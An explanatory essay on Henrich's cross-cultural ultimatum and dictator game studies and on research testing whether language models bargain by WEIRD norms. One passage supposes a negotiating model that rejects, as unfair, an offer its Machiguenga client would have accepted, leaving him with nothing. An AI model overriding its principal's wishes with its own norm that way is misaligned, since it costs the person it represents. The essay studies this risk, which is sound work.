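# Henrich's cross-cultural ultimatum game studies and the bargaining norms of language models

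## The ultimatum game and the argument about AI

The ultimatum game is a bargaining experiment for two people. One proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the second person rejects it, both leave with nothing. Economists and psychologists have run thousands of versions since the early 1980s, mostly with university students. In the 1990s the anthropologist Joseph Henrich took the game to a village in the Peruvian Amazon. A larger team later took it to foragers, herders and small farmers in other parts of the world, and found that bargaining varied greatly between societies.

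Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from huge amounts of human writing. If people learn how to bargain from their society, a model trained mainly on writing from one kind of society may bargain the way that society does, even when it acts for someone from elsewhere.

### What self-interest predicts

An experimenter sets aside a sum, the stake, for two anonymous players. The first player, the proposer, offers the second player, the responder, a share of it. If the responder accepts, the responder gets that share and the proposer keeps the rest. If the responder rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The players play only once and cannot haggle, so they have no reputation to protect and no later round in which to take revenge.

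In the self-interest model, players are purely selfish, so proposers offer the minimum and responders accept it. *Does Culture Matter in Economic Behavior?* (Henrich, 2000) uses a stake of $20 that players can divide only in whole dollars. A selfish responder who is offered $1 accepts it because the alternative is nothing, and would accept any larger offer for the same reason. A selfish proposer who knows this offers $1 and keeps $19.

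The prediction assumes that both players care only about their own money and that each knows this about the other. Without the second assumption, a selfish proposer may still offer half, for fear that the responder is less selfish. A selfish proposer would also do best to offer half if the responder could commit to refusing anything less. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than thirty years of ultimatum bargaining experiments*, note that such threats can make any division of the stake an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player gains by changing alone). In the self-interest model, these threats are empty, because once a small offer has been made, refusing it only costs the responder money.

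### What students did instead

In 1977 Werner Güth, an economist then at the University of Cologne, got 1,000 German marks for experiments. He and two students, Rolf Schmittberger and Bernd Schwarze, ran the first ultimatum game and published it in 1982. According to Falk's lecture notes, *Experimental and behavioral economics*, the average offer was 37% of the stake, and 7 of the 21 proposers offered exactly half. Experience brought the players only a little closer to the prediction. In a second round a week later, the average offer was 32%, and responders rejected 5 of the 21 offers.

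Many experiments with students followed, and their results are very consistent. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) summarize them in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*. Offers average 40% to 45%, the most common offer is 50%, and responders reject 20% offers about half the time. Raising the stakes, even to three months' income, changes these results little.

Self-interest explains the rejections less easily than it explains the offers. A responder who turns down 20% of the stake gives up that amount to make sure the proposer gets nothing. If responders reject low offers, a generous offer may earn the proposer more than a low one. Suppose the stake is 100 and responders accept an offer of 20 half the time. A proposer who offers 20 keeps 80 half the time and nothing otherwise, which averages 40. An offer of 50 that responders always accept earns 50. The proposer's average income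 from an offer is the remainder of the stake multiplied by the chance that the responder accepts, and the income-maximizing offer is the one that makes this product largest.

An offer of 40% leaves the proposer 60%, so it earns more than an equal split as long as responders accept it more than five times in six. Güth and Kocher report that in the student data, either the equal split or an offer of around 40% earns proposers the most. So we can't tell from a 45% offer alone whether a student wants to be fair or has made a decent guess about what the other player will accept.

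The dictator game helps to separate fairness from fear of rejection. The first player divides the money as before, but the second player can't reject the division, so a first player who cares only about money gives nothing. Among students the most common gift is zero, but the average is usually 20% to 30% of the stake. That is well below the average ultimatum offer, which suggests that both motives are at work. Forsythe, Horowitz and colleagues (1994), in *Fairness in simple bargaining experiments*, ran both games and found significantly different results when they paid the players, so the wish to be fair could not explain ultimatum offers by itself. They also found that the ultimatum results did not replicate when nobody got paid, which may matter when the players are computer programs with no use for money.

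The dictator game is not a pure measure of generosity either, because some of the giving seems to come from the choices on offer. Zhang and Ortmann (2014) re-analyzed the experiments that Engel (2011) pooled in *Dictator games* and found that people give less when the rules also let them take money from the other player.

Henrich's later work also uses a third experiment, the public goods game. Each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund. The experimenter increases the fund by half or doubles it, then shares it out equally, whatever each member put in. A player who cared only about money would contribute nothing, but students contribute 40% to 60% on average.

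### Why students could not settle the matter

By the late 1990s researchers had run the ultimatum game in several countries. Henrich lists average offers of 45% in Pittsburgh and Tokyo and 44% in Tucson and in Yogyakarta, Indonesia. Jerusalem was the exception, at 36%. Many economists took the similar results as a sign that humans have an inborn sense of fairness, or an inborn taste for punishing unfair people, and built new models on that basis.

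But nearly all the players were university students. Whether in Tokyo or Pittsburgh, they were young, had spent most of their lives in school, and lived in market economies where people deal with strangers for money every day. Students everywhere should offer a bit under half if all humans share a sense of fairness, but also if people pick it up from life in a modern market society. Running the game at another university in another country would not help to choose between these explanations, so researchers needed to run it with people who had grown up in a very different way.

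Henrich ran the ultimatum game with the Machiguenga, who live in the tropical forest of southeastern Peru. They hunt, fish, gather and grow manioc, a starchy root. Each family produces nearly everything it needs, cooperation beyond the family is rare, and people almost never do business with strangers. The games took place in Camisea, a village with about 70 adults, for a stake of 20 soles. A local schoolteacher repeated the rules in Machiguenga, and players had to answer practice questions correctly to take part. Henrich left out several people who still could not answer them after half an hour of explanation.

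For comparison, Henrich ran nearly the same game with anthropology graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles. This group was also a community of about 70 people of roughly the same age. Both groups knew Henrich, who explained the rules to each. The $160 stake, like the 20 soles in Camisea, was worth about 2.3 days' pay.

| | Machiguenga | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of players | 21 | 15 |
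| Average offer | 26% | 48% |
| Most common offer | 15% | 50% |
| Offers below 20% | 10 | 0 |
| Offers that responders rejected | 1 | 0 |

The Machiguenga responders came close to the self-interest model. They accepted nine of the ten offers below 20%, and several told Henrich that they would take any money, however much the proposer kept. They considered it bad luck to have drawn the responder's role and did not seem to feel cheated. The proposers fit the model less well, since people who expect nearly any offer to be accepted have no selfish reason to give away a quarter of the stake.

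In Los Angeles, players said they would reject unfair offers, usually meaning less than 25%. Some proposers made an income-maximizing calculation, explaining that most people would probably accept less than half but that they wanted to be sure of their $80. Nobody made a low offer, though, so the students never had to act on what they said about rejection. The evidence that Americans reject such offers comes from other experiments.

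Henrich concluded that people learn from those around them what counts as a fair offer and what deserves punishment. The few Machiguenga who offered half fit this conclusion, since they had all had more contact with Westerners, especially North American missionaries. But the study covered 21 pairs in one village, and the comparison with Los Angeles could not match the groups on everything, including schooling. Henrich made the conclusion conditional on replication elsewhere. A larger team, including Henrich and Boyd, then took the game to fifteen small-scale societies and reported in *In Search of Homo Economicus* that average offers ranged from 26% to 58%.

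In *The Weirdest People in the World?*, Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan (2010) extended the doubt from bargaining to psychology in general. They called the usual subjects of behavioral research WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. They cite a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of the subjects came from Western industrialized countries, which hold 12% of the world's population. They also argue that WEIRD subjects are a poor stand-in for everyone else because they fall near one end of the human range on many of the tasks the paper reviews, from visual illusions to economic games.

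### From human players to language models

Developers make a language model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a short chunk of text, across an enormous body of writing. According to Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, the model picks up the patterns of language and basic facts about the world this way. In the second stage, post-training, developers adjust the model until it behaves as an assistant. They show it examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, which strengthens behavior that earns a high score from human raters or an automatic grader. This training can also change how the model behaves in situations unlike the examples. In 2026 Anthropic described training a model on a small set of conversations in which it advises someone about an ethical dilemma. This cut misbehavior to zero on a different test, in which the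 model faced an ethical dilemma of its own and could act on it with software tools.

So a model could acquire a bargaining norm at either stage, whether or not anyone meant to teach it one. Anthropic's *Claude's constitution*, a document about how the company wants its models to behave, contains the expectation that Claude will reason with human concepts by default, because of the human text in its training. The obvious next question is which humans wrote that text. The argument that links Henrich's experiments to language models is a reconstruction, pieced together from claims about people and claims about models, and it has four steps:

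1. Bargaining norms, the shared expectations in a group about what to offer, what to accept and what to refuse, differ between societies, and people learn them.
2. Language models learn mostly from text and feedback that come from WEIRD societies.
3. So by default, when nobody has given them a persona or a culture to represent, models bargain by WEIRD norms.
4. They keep doing so when they act for people from other societies, or when a user asks them to represent such people.

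The word "learn" in the first step matters because a model does not grow up in a village or earn a living. It can learn only the parts of a norm that appear in what people write or in how they rate answers. Many Machiguenga found it hard to explain why they accepted so little. If they make low offers because of how they live, and seldom put the reasons into words, then text may convey their norm poorly or not at all.

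The third step does not follow automatically from the second. WEIRD writing includes Henrich's own papers about the Machiguenga and economics textbooks that derive the self-interest prediction. A model trained on this writing could play like a Los Angeles student or like the selfish player in the textbooks. Post-training could also push it toward a politeness that no human population shows when money is at stake. *Which Humans?*, a later paper by Henrich and other researchers, examines a broader version of the question.

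Students in Tokyo and Yogyakarta offer about as much as students in Pittsburgh, so a 45% offer from a model doesn't show that it follows a specifically Western norm. Evidence for the third step has to go beyond the average offer and include, for example, which offers the model rejects and how closely its play matches that of one population and not others.

The fourth step could fail even if the first three hold, because a model might have WEIRD habits but drop them when told whom it is working for. This step also matters most in practice. Suppose a model negotiates for a Machiguenga coffee grower and follows the norms of the Los Angeles students. A buyer offers the grower 20% of the gain from a deal. The grower would have accepted, but the model rejects the offer as unfair, and the grower gets nothing.

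## How bargaining differs across small-scale societies, and whether markets explain it

Twelve experienced field researchers met several behavioral economists in Los Angeles in November 1997 and planned a larger test to find out whether the Machiguenga results were a fluke. They adapted the ultimatum game for remote places where many players could not read, then ran it in fifteen small-scale societies in twelve countries. They published a short paper in 2001, the book *Foundations of Human Sociality* in 2004 and a longer article in 2005.

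### Fifteen societies

In the 2005 article, Henrich and colleagues count three groups of foragers, six of slash-and-burn gardeners, four of nomadic herders and two of small farmers. A total of 564 pairs played the game, and players did not know who their partners were. The stake was usually worth one or two days' wages. The researchers left out anyone who did not seem to understand the game.

The 2001 paper by Henrich and colleagues has a table with eighteen rows for the fifteen societies because the researchers split three of them in two: the Hadza of Tanzania by camp size, the Sangu of Tanzania into farmers and herders, and the Shona of Zimbabwe into resettled and unresettled villagers. The selection below uses the 2005 figures.

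| Group | Country | Average offer | Rejections, all offers | Rejections, offers of 20% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Hadza, small camps | Tanzania | 27% | 8 of 29 | 5 of 16 |
| Tsimané | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Gnau | Papua New Guinea | 38% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Hadza, largest camp | Tanzania | 40% | 5 of 26 | 4 of 5 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
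| Aché | Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Lamalera | Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (invented offers) | 3 of 8 (invented offers) |

The 2001 paper reported slightly higher average offers for the Aché (51%) and the Lamalera (58%). The Lamalera rejections are not comparable with the others because Michael Alvard, who ran the game there, gave responders made-up offers averaging 30% of the stake to find out whether they would reject low ones.

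Rejection rates do not track offer sizes across societies, so a group's average offer is only part of its bargaining norm. Nearly half of the Tsimané offers were 30% of the stake or less, and responders accepted all of them. The Hadza rejected almost a quarter of all offers. The Au and Gnau rejected hyper-fair offers, those above half the stake, about as often as low ones.

The self-interest model failed in every society. In about half of them, responders behaved roughly as it predicts and almost never refused money, but proposers everywhere offered well above the minimum. Caution may partly explain these offers. In six groups, the average offer was just above the income-maximizing offer that a very pessimistic proposer would choose, as if people guessed the highest offer anyone might refuse and then added a little.

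Caution about rejection can't fully explain the offers, because people also gave in dictator games, where the recipient can't reject. The Orma, herders in Kenya, gave 31% on average, the Tsimané 32% and the Hadza 20%. Few or no people in these groups kept everything, unlike students.

### What the players thought they were doing

Henrich and colleagues suggest that people faced with a strange experiment asked themselves what familiar situation it resembled, then did whatever was proper in that situation.

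Among the Au and Gnau, accepting even an unrequested gift creates a debt. The giver can demand repayment at an awkward time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support, and until then the receiver ranks below the giver. People there often refuse very large gifts, so they may have seen an offer of 60% of the stake as a debt to avoid.

The Hadza share meat widely but grudgingly, because they fear gossip and exclusion if they don't. Some hunters wait outside camp until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. In the game, many Hadza proposers tried to keep most of the stake, and some responders punished them for it. Aché hunters, by contrast, leave their kill at the edge of camp, often claiming to have caught nothing, and others find it and divide it among the households.

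Whaling crews in Lamalera hunt in large canoes, and after a big catch a designated person divides the whale by fixed rules among the crew, the sailmaker and others in the community. In the ultimatum game, proposers there divided packs of cigarettes worth ten days' wages, which may have felt like dividing a whale. Nearly two thirds of them offered exactly half, and most of the rest offered more.

These readings are plausible, but the researchers mostly arrived at them after seeing the results. Someone who knows a society well can probably find a custom to match either a high offer or a low one. The Hadza and the Aché both share meat, for example, so the explanation depends on how each group feels about sharing it. The Aché case is weaker still because Kim Hill, who ran the game there, explained it to the players by comparing it to the way the Aché divide the fat of game animals, so they did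 not make that comparison unaided.

The Orma provide better evidence. When they heard the rules of the public goods game, they called it the harambee game, after the collections that Kenyan villages hold to build a school or a road. Richer households are expected to give more to a harambee, and richer Orma gave more in the game. Nobody compared the ultimatum game to a harambee, and wealth made no difference to offers in that game. This pattern could easily have failed to appear, but only 24 men played the public goods game.

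### Markets and cooperation

The researchers also ranked all fifteen societies on two features of economic life that might explain their differences in bargaining. The first, market integration, is how much people rely on market exchange in daily life. The second, payoffs to cooperation, is how much a group's livelihood gains from working with people outside the family. The Machiguenga and Tsimané ranked lowest on payoffs to cooperation, and the Lamalera whalers ranked highest.

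The reasoning was that people who trade often get used to rules for dealing fairly with strangers, and people who hunt whales together need rules for sharing the catch. In the 2001 study, the rankings for trade and cooperation both predicted average offers. The standardized coefficients were about 0.3, so a society one standard deviation higher on either ranking made offers about 0.3 standard deviations higher. Together, the rankings explained 68% of the variance in average offers between groups.

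The 2005 article gives a lower figure, 47%. By then the researchers had replaced the market ranking with an average of three rankings: market exchange, settlement size and political complexity. They had also revised some of the offers, and the 47% is adjusted for the number of predictors. The two figures are therefore not strictly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to rely on the 68%. The coefficients were larger in 2005, about 0.5.

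Both percentages describe differences between group averages, but individual offers varied far more. Group membership accounted for only about 12% of the variance in those offers. Sex, age, schooling and wealth relative to neighbors did not predict offers across the whole sample once the researchers controlled for group.

A person's own dealings with the market explained little about how much they offered. In six societies, people who worked for wages offered no more than people who didn't, and the Orma were the only clear exception. People in Tsimané villages near the market town of San Borja offered no more than those in remote ones. The anthropologist Tracer chose one Au and one Gnau village in Papua New Guinea because they were close neighbors with different exposure to the cash economy, but people in both played in much the same way.

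If trading teaches people to be fair to strangers, those who trade more should make higher offers. Henrich and colleagues could reply that a whole community shares a norm, so people who never sell anything may learn it from neighbors who do. That could explain why individuals who trade more don't offer more, but not why offers didn't rise with market contact across the Tsimané villages or between Tracer's two villages. Those villages may have differed too little in market contact for an effect to show.

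### The second project

Henrich and a partly new team then ran a second round with better measures and published it in *Science* as *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010). They tested 2,148 people in fifteen populations, ten of them new. Most of the fifteen were small-scale societies, but the sample also included workers in Accra, Ghana, and people in rural Missouri.

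This time the researchers measured market integration instead of ranking it by judgment. They used the share of calories that each household bought rather than grew, hunted or fished, averaged over the community. The Hadza bought none of their calories, the Tsimané 7%, and people in Accra and Missouri all of them.

They also changed how responders played. Before hearing the real offer, each responder stated whether they would accept 0%, 10%, 20% and so on, which revealed their minimum acceptable offer. In the first project, responders reacted only to the offer they got, so in a generous society hardly anyone had the chance to refuse a low one.

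The team added a third-party punishment game to the ultimatum and dictator games. One player divides a stake, such as $100, with a second player, who must accept the split. A third player has $50 and can pay $10 of it to take $30 away from the first, though someone who cared only about their own money would never do so.

Offers rose with market integration in all three games. An increase of 20 percentage points in the share of calories people bought was associated with offers about 2 points higher in the ultimatum game and 3.4 points higher in the dictator game. The dictator result matters most for the market explanation because fear of rejection can't produce it. Market integration alone accounted for 52% of the variation between the populations' average dictator offers. The main exception was again in New Guinea, where the Au bought only 1% of their calories but made fairly high offers.

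The evidence for religion was much weaker. Christians and Muslims offered 6 to 10 points more than others in the dictator and ultimatum games, but no more in the third-party game. The effect disappeared when the researchers compared people only within the same continent. About 89% of the sample belonged to a world religion, which left few people to compare them with. Henrich treats the finding as tentative.

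People in larger communities were more willing to punish low offers. In the team's statistical model, the most common minimum acceptable offer is zero in a community of 50 people and half the stake in a community of 5,000. Henrich argues that gossip and reputation discourage cheating in small groups, while in large groups ordinary members have to punish cheats themselves, even when doing so leaves them worse off.

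After controlling for community size, people in more market-integrated communities were willing to accept slightly lower offers in the ultimatum game. So making high offers and refusing low ones seem to have different causes, even though students do both.

### Objections to the market explanation

The first project covered fifteen societies, which the field researchers ranked by standing in a line and swapping places with their neighbors until everyone agreed on the order. What they already knew about the offers could have influenced their rankings. Henrich and colleagues switched adjacent societies in the rankings to check whether small errors would matter, and the results held up. For political complexity, they also asked an outside expert who had not seen the results, and his ranking closely matched Henrich's. Counting calories addressed the problem better because it removed the researchers'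 judgment from the measure, but there were still only fifteen populations.

Different researchers also ran the first games in slightly different ways, which might explain some of the variation. But offers varied widely even where the researcher and instructions stayed the same. John Patton ran the game in a part of Ecuador where two peoples, the Achuar and the Quichua, live together and often intermarry. He paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of rejection. The Achuar offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%.

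It is harder to show that markets cause the differences in bargaining. In a commentary printed with the 2005 article, Terence Burnham and Robert Kurzban point out that researchers can't assign people to cultures at random, and that the market finding is open to many interpretations. Henrich and colleagues concede in the article that they can't tell which way the influence runs. A habit of treating strangers fairly might come first and make trade easier. Market integration also had a correlation above 0.9 in their data with both political complexity and how often people deal with strangers, so any of the three might explain the differences. The second project controlled for income, wealth, schooling and community size, which rules out some alternatives, but its evidence is still a correlation.

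Henrich's theory also holds that norms of fairness toward strangers spread together with markets and large societies in the distant past. The 2025 article *Markets, Religion, Community Size and the Evolution of Fairness?* disputes this account, which assumes that early humans dealt mostly with kin. The correlation between markets and fairness among living populations does not depend on which view of prehistory is right.

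The argument about language models does not depend on whether markets cause the differences, because its first step requires only that bargaining norms differ between societies and that people learn them. The two projects establish the differences well. Their evidence for learning is less direct, and comes mainly from the findings that neighboring groups can play very differently and that age, sex and wealth explain very little of how people play.

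Some critics doubt that people everywhere understand an anonymous game for cash in the same way. In another commentary on the 2005 article, the economist Ken Binmore argues that players start with whatever social norm the setting brings to mind, then adapt as they gain experience. When students repeat a public goods game with new partners, about 90% end up contributing nothing. On this view, a single round reflects a habit from daily life. Henrich and colleagues believe something similar, but Binmore disputes their claim that the results refute standard economics.

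Burnham and Kurzban suggest that players may instead give because they feel watched. In experiments they cite, pictures of eyes raised contributions by around 30%. Henrich and colleagues talked to many participants after the games and were convinced that most did not expect their choices to become public. In the second project, they also ran versions in which the experimenter could not see who chose what, and concluded that differences in perceived anonymity were unlikely to explain the main results.

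Cash could also distort the results if people with little experience of money treat it differently from food. Sorokowski, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared* with 109 Tsimané and 85 Poles, each of whom played a dictator game with money, food or everyday objects. Both groups shared all three in similar ways. Henrich sees cash and anonymity as an advantage because they remove cues of kinship, friendship and rank, so players fall back on their local norm for dealing with outsiders. If he is right, the games measure that norm and are weak evidence of how generous people are to family and friends.

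In 2011 Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace challenged the idea that the differences were cultural. They compared villages of a single people and found that about 4% of the variation in money games lay between villages, which they considered comparable to the 12% between societies in the first project. They concluded that local ecology and demography drive cooperation. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2012), in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior*, replied with figures from the second project, where 23.5% of the variation in ultimatum offers lay between populations and only 3% between communities of the same population. For minimum acceptable offers the figures were 29.5% and 1.8%.

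The reply is convincing on the comparison between peoples and villages, since the differences between peoples were several times larger. But more than 70% of the variation in ultimatum offers was between individuals in the same community, and many Tsimané offers differed from the typical Tsimané offer.

### Later tests among the Hadza

The Hadza are a useful test because markets have reached some of their camps and not others. In *Do religious and market-based institutions promote cooperation in Hadza hunter-gatherers?*, Stagnaro, Stibbard-Hawkes and Apicella report on games with 172 people in fifteen camps in 2014. Some camps were near Mangola, a village where Hadza trade and earn money from tourists, and others were deep in the bush. Each player divided ten tokens, each worth a quarter cup of maize. The recipient was either a Hadza from another camp or a Datoga, one of the neighboring herders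 with whom the Hadza have a history of conflict.

Market exposure made little difference to giving overall. Players in both kinds of camp gave an average of 1.5 tokens to a distant Hadza. Players near the market gave 1.1 tokens to a Datoga, while players in the bush gave 0.7. This difference fits Henrich's theory quite well, since the theory is about how people treat outsiders. But the evidence is thin, because Stagnaro and colleagues had not planned all of these comparisons before collecting the data, and they note that Hadza who are friendlier to outsiders may choose to live near the market.

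Hadza share food partly because people ask for it or take it, but the usual games seldom let anyone take, as a researcher explains in PsyPost's *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*. In more recent games, run in 2019, the anthropologist Kristopher Smith and colleagues therefore let 117 Hadza either give tokens, each worth a banana chip, to a campmate or take the campmate's tokens. Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers* gives the results, which the team published in *PNAS Nexus*.

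Of the players who started with more than their campmate, 41% gave some away and 30% took even more. Of those who started with less, 59% took tokens, often more than they needed to equalize. The most common choice was to take everything. Smith and colleagues conclude that demands from people who have less, along with outside norms of fairness, sustain Hadza sharing more than any personal preference for equality does. An anonymous game removes the person making the demand, so a Hadza player may make a low offer because the experiment doesn't trigger the usual sharing norm.

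Hadza who knew more about market societies were less likely to take from someone who had less than they did. But they were also more accepting of inequality in general, which would be surprising if contact with markets simply taught people to split things evenly.

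## Whether language models bargain like people from WEIRD societies

The claim that language models are WEIRD comes mainly from surveys. *Which Humans?* (Atari, Xue and colleagues, 2023) compared answers to the World Values Survey from GPT, OpenAI's family of models, with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. The survey covers subjects such as religion, trust, politics and family life. The team put each question to GPT 1,000 times because its answers vary from run to run.

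GPT's answers were closest to those of the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Great Britain, Australia and Germany. Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan were among the farthest away. Across the 49 nations with the necessary data, GPT's answers tracked a nation's average answers less closely as the nation's cultural distance from the United States grew, with a correlation of -0.70.

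Resemblance to GPT correlated even more strongly with national income, at 0.85, so GPT's answers may reflect wealth as much as Western culture. GPT was closest to WEIRD nations, but it was an outlier among all the nations on two of the main dimensions in the data.

Two smaller tests gave similar results. Given the words "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", WEIRD people tend to pair hair with beard because they belong to the same category, while many other people pair hair with shampoo because they are used together. GPT's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. When asked how an average person might complete the sentence "I am...", GPT mostly listed personal traits, as WEIRD people do, and few family ties or social roles.

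None of these tests involved bargaining. No money depends on survey answers, and people don't always do what they say. The students in Los Angeles told Henrich they would refuse low offers but never had to. So *Which Humans?* supports the second step of the argument, that models learn mostly from WEIRD sources, much better than the third, that they bargain by WEIRD norms.

### Does the training text explain the survey answers?

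Atari and colleagues thought WEIRD training data was the most likely cause but did not test this. In *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025) offer some support. They ranked countries by how closely people's survey answers resembled those of a model, then checked whether Western countries ranked highest. The correlation was 0.28 for GPT-3.5 and 0.25 for GPT-4, but only 0.14 for Qwen, a Chinese model, and 0.11 for BLOOM, whose training text covers 46 languages. The training-data explanation predicts this pattern, but the study covered only five models, and they differ in many other ways, including their post-training.

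In *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), two other Chinese models, both from the company DeepSeek, answered a questionnaire about national culture more like Americans than like Chinese people, even when the questions were in Chinese. GPT-5 did the same. The older GPT-4's answers were closer to China's when the questions were in English, which is surprising given its training text. The questionnaire asked what "the average person" feels, so the answers may describe people in general rather than the models' own views.

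In August 2026, Nguyen and Ahmad questioned the whole method in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*. They gave twelve models ten survey questions that social scientists use to place countries on a two-dimensional map of values. Ten models answered enough questions to be placed on the map, and all ten, including four made in China, fell in the self-expression half, where earlier studies had put GPT. But changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, a gap as large as that between some countries. For 42% of model-question pairs, the noise was larger than the differences between models.

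Nguyen and Ahmad conclude that the models' Western position has less to do with training data than with the survey, a short set of English questions reduced to two numbers. They show convincingly that the results are noisy, so one model's exact position shouldn't be given much weight. Their explanation for the Western position is less convincing. Random noise would scatter the models across the map, so the survey would have to push them all in one direction. It may do so, since both unusual tones they tried moved models toward self-expression on average, but the models were also on the self-expression side with the neutral prompt.

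A company's nationality is also a poor indicator of what text its models were trained on. Qwen's training text is largely Chinese and English, so English writing could have shaped its answers too. AceGPT-7B, which was built for Arabic speakers, might have been a better test, but it refused to answer a question about national pride and so was never placed on the map. The Western lean in survey answers is well established, and training text is a plausible cause, but these comparisons can't isolate its effect.

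### How models play without a persona

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) made the first well-known attempt to run the ultimatum game on language models in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*. They wrote a short scene with invented characters in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10 and offers Ms. Huang $4, and the model completed a sentence about whether she accepts or rejects the offer. They ran this for 10,000 pairs of names and every whole-dollar offer from $0 to $10.

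With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, the characters nearly always accepted offers of half or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do in experiments. Smaller models accepted at about the same rate whatever the offer. Male characters accepted $2 from a woman about 60% of the time, while female characters accepted $2 from a man about 20% of the time. The surnames came from the US census, so the model was arguably writing American characters rather than playing as it would by default.

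Later researchers asked models to play for themselves. Mei and colleagues compared ChatGPT with human players in several games. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reused those games and the human data with four newer models. The study gave the models no persona and collected 100 valid answers for each role.

GPT-4o gave away exactly $50 of $100 every time in the dictator game. As responder in the ultimatum game, it said every time that the smallest offer it would accept was $1. As dictators, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B all gave more than the human players did. As responders, GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B would all accept smaller offers than the humans would.

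GPT-4o does not play much like WEIRD students, who usually give much less as dictators and often refuse low offers. Its generosity could be an exaggerated WEIRD norm, since dictator gifts rose with market integration in Henrich's second project. Its willingness to accept $1 cannot be explained this way, because people in large communities demanded the highest offers. In this respect GPT-4o is more like the Aché of Paraguay, who rejected no offers, though it is unlikely to have learned this from them.

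Other models also often split the money equally. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) ran the dictator game on eight models with ten neutral wordings of the instructions. Most models tended to split the money evenly, and when they didn't, they usually gave away more than half. Grok 3 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3 70B often gave away most of it. Qwen 2.5 7B was the exception and more often kept more than half. Gemini also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous.

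The most recent figures come from *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave away 46.4% on average with a neutral prompt, close to the 49.1% it gave when told to be generous. It came near the human average only when told to be selfish, giving 22.1%, compared with 28% for people in Engel's pooled experiments.

All of these models are well behind the leading ones of late 2026, which may play differently.

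### Why a matching average proves little

Guan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, ran the ultimatum game among simulated people with profiles from the World Values Survey. The average offer was 41%, which they take as a sign of human-like play because it falls in the usual experimental range of 40% to 50%. In *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), models' first offers to each other averaged 43% in English.

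An average offer of 41% does not show that a model has picked up the norms of American students in particular. Students offer about that much, but so did the Sangu of Tanzania (41% to 42%), the Achuar of Ecuador (42% to 43%), and the Au of Papua New Guinea (43%).

The average also depends on the setup. When Guan and colleagues had their agents play ten rounds, the average offer fell from 40% in the first round to 27% in the last, which is roughly what the Machiguenga offered. Matching a society's average offer therefore doesn't show that the agents share its culture.

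Refusals are more informative than offers, because peoples who make similar offers can differ in what they refuse. The Au refused offers above half about as often as low ones, which would baffle students. Text-davinci-002 almost always accepted offers above half in Aher's scenes, so it did not play like the Au. It refused very low offers, which fits students. But the Hadza in their largest camp also offered nearly as much as students and rejected most low offers, so a match on both offers and refusals can still leave more than one candidate society.

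To learn which offers a model rejects, researchers have to give it offers that it would not make itself. When one model plays both roles and always offers half, the responder never receives a low offer. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, avoided this problem by giving responders a fixed series of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100. The series included no offers above half, so it can't detect the Au pattern of rejecting such offers.

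A population's norm also includes how much its members differ. People in the same community make quite different offers, while GPT-4o gave the same answer 100 times in a row in two of its roles. It still passed a test that Wang and colleagues used to see whether a model's choices could be mistaken for a person's. The test draws one choice from the model and one from a person, then compares how typical each is of people. A model can do well by always making a common choice, even though no real group is that uniform.

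### Where the fair offers come from

A model's fair offers could come from training on text from WEIRD societies, but also from post-training, memory of published experiments or the wording of the prompt. Einwiller and colleagues list several such explanations and say they are hard to isolate, though some of the experiments help separate them.

Wording affects the results. When Wang and colleagues made their models choose from a list of amounts instead of writing any number, the results changed significantly in 11 of 20 comparisons. The list went up in steps of $5, so it didn't include GPT-4o's usual answer of $1. In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Gemini was far more generous when the money was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin", though the two terms mean the same thing.

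The system prompt, the instructions a developer puts before the user's first message, can also change how a model plays. Einwiller and colleagues found that short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" made little difference to most models. They also tried longer prompts from real chatbots. The DeepSeek and Grok prompts made several models more generous, including Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini, while the Claude prompt had little effect. A company that builds a negotiating agent will write its own system prompt, so the agent may bargain differently from the same model tested without one.

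Examples have a similar effect. In *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct six worked examples before it responded to an offer. The lowest offer it would accept varied between about 10 and 40 points out of 100, depending on how many of the examples ended in acceptance. It is hard to say that a model has a WEIRD norm of refusal if six examples can move its threshold across most of the range in which human groups differ. People also react to framing, though, as the Orma did when a public goods game reminded them of a harambee.

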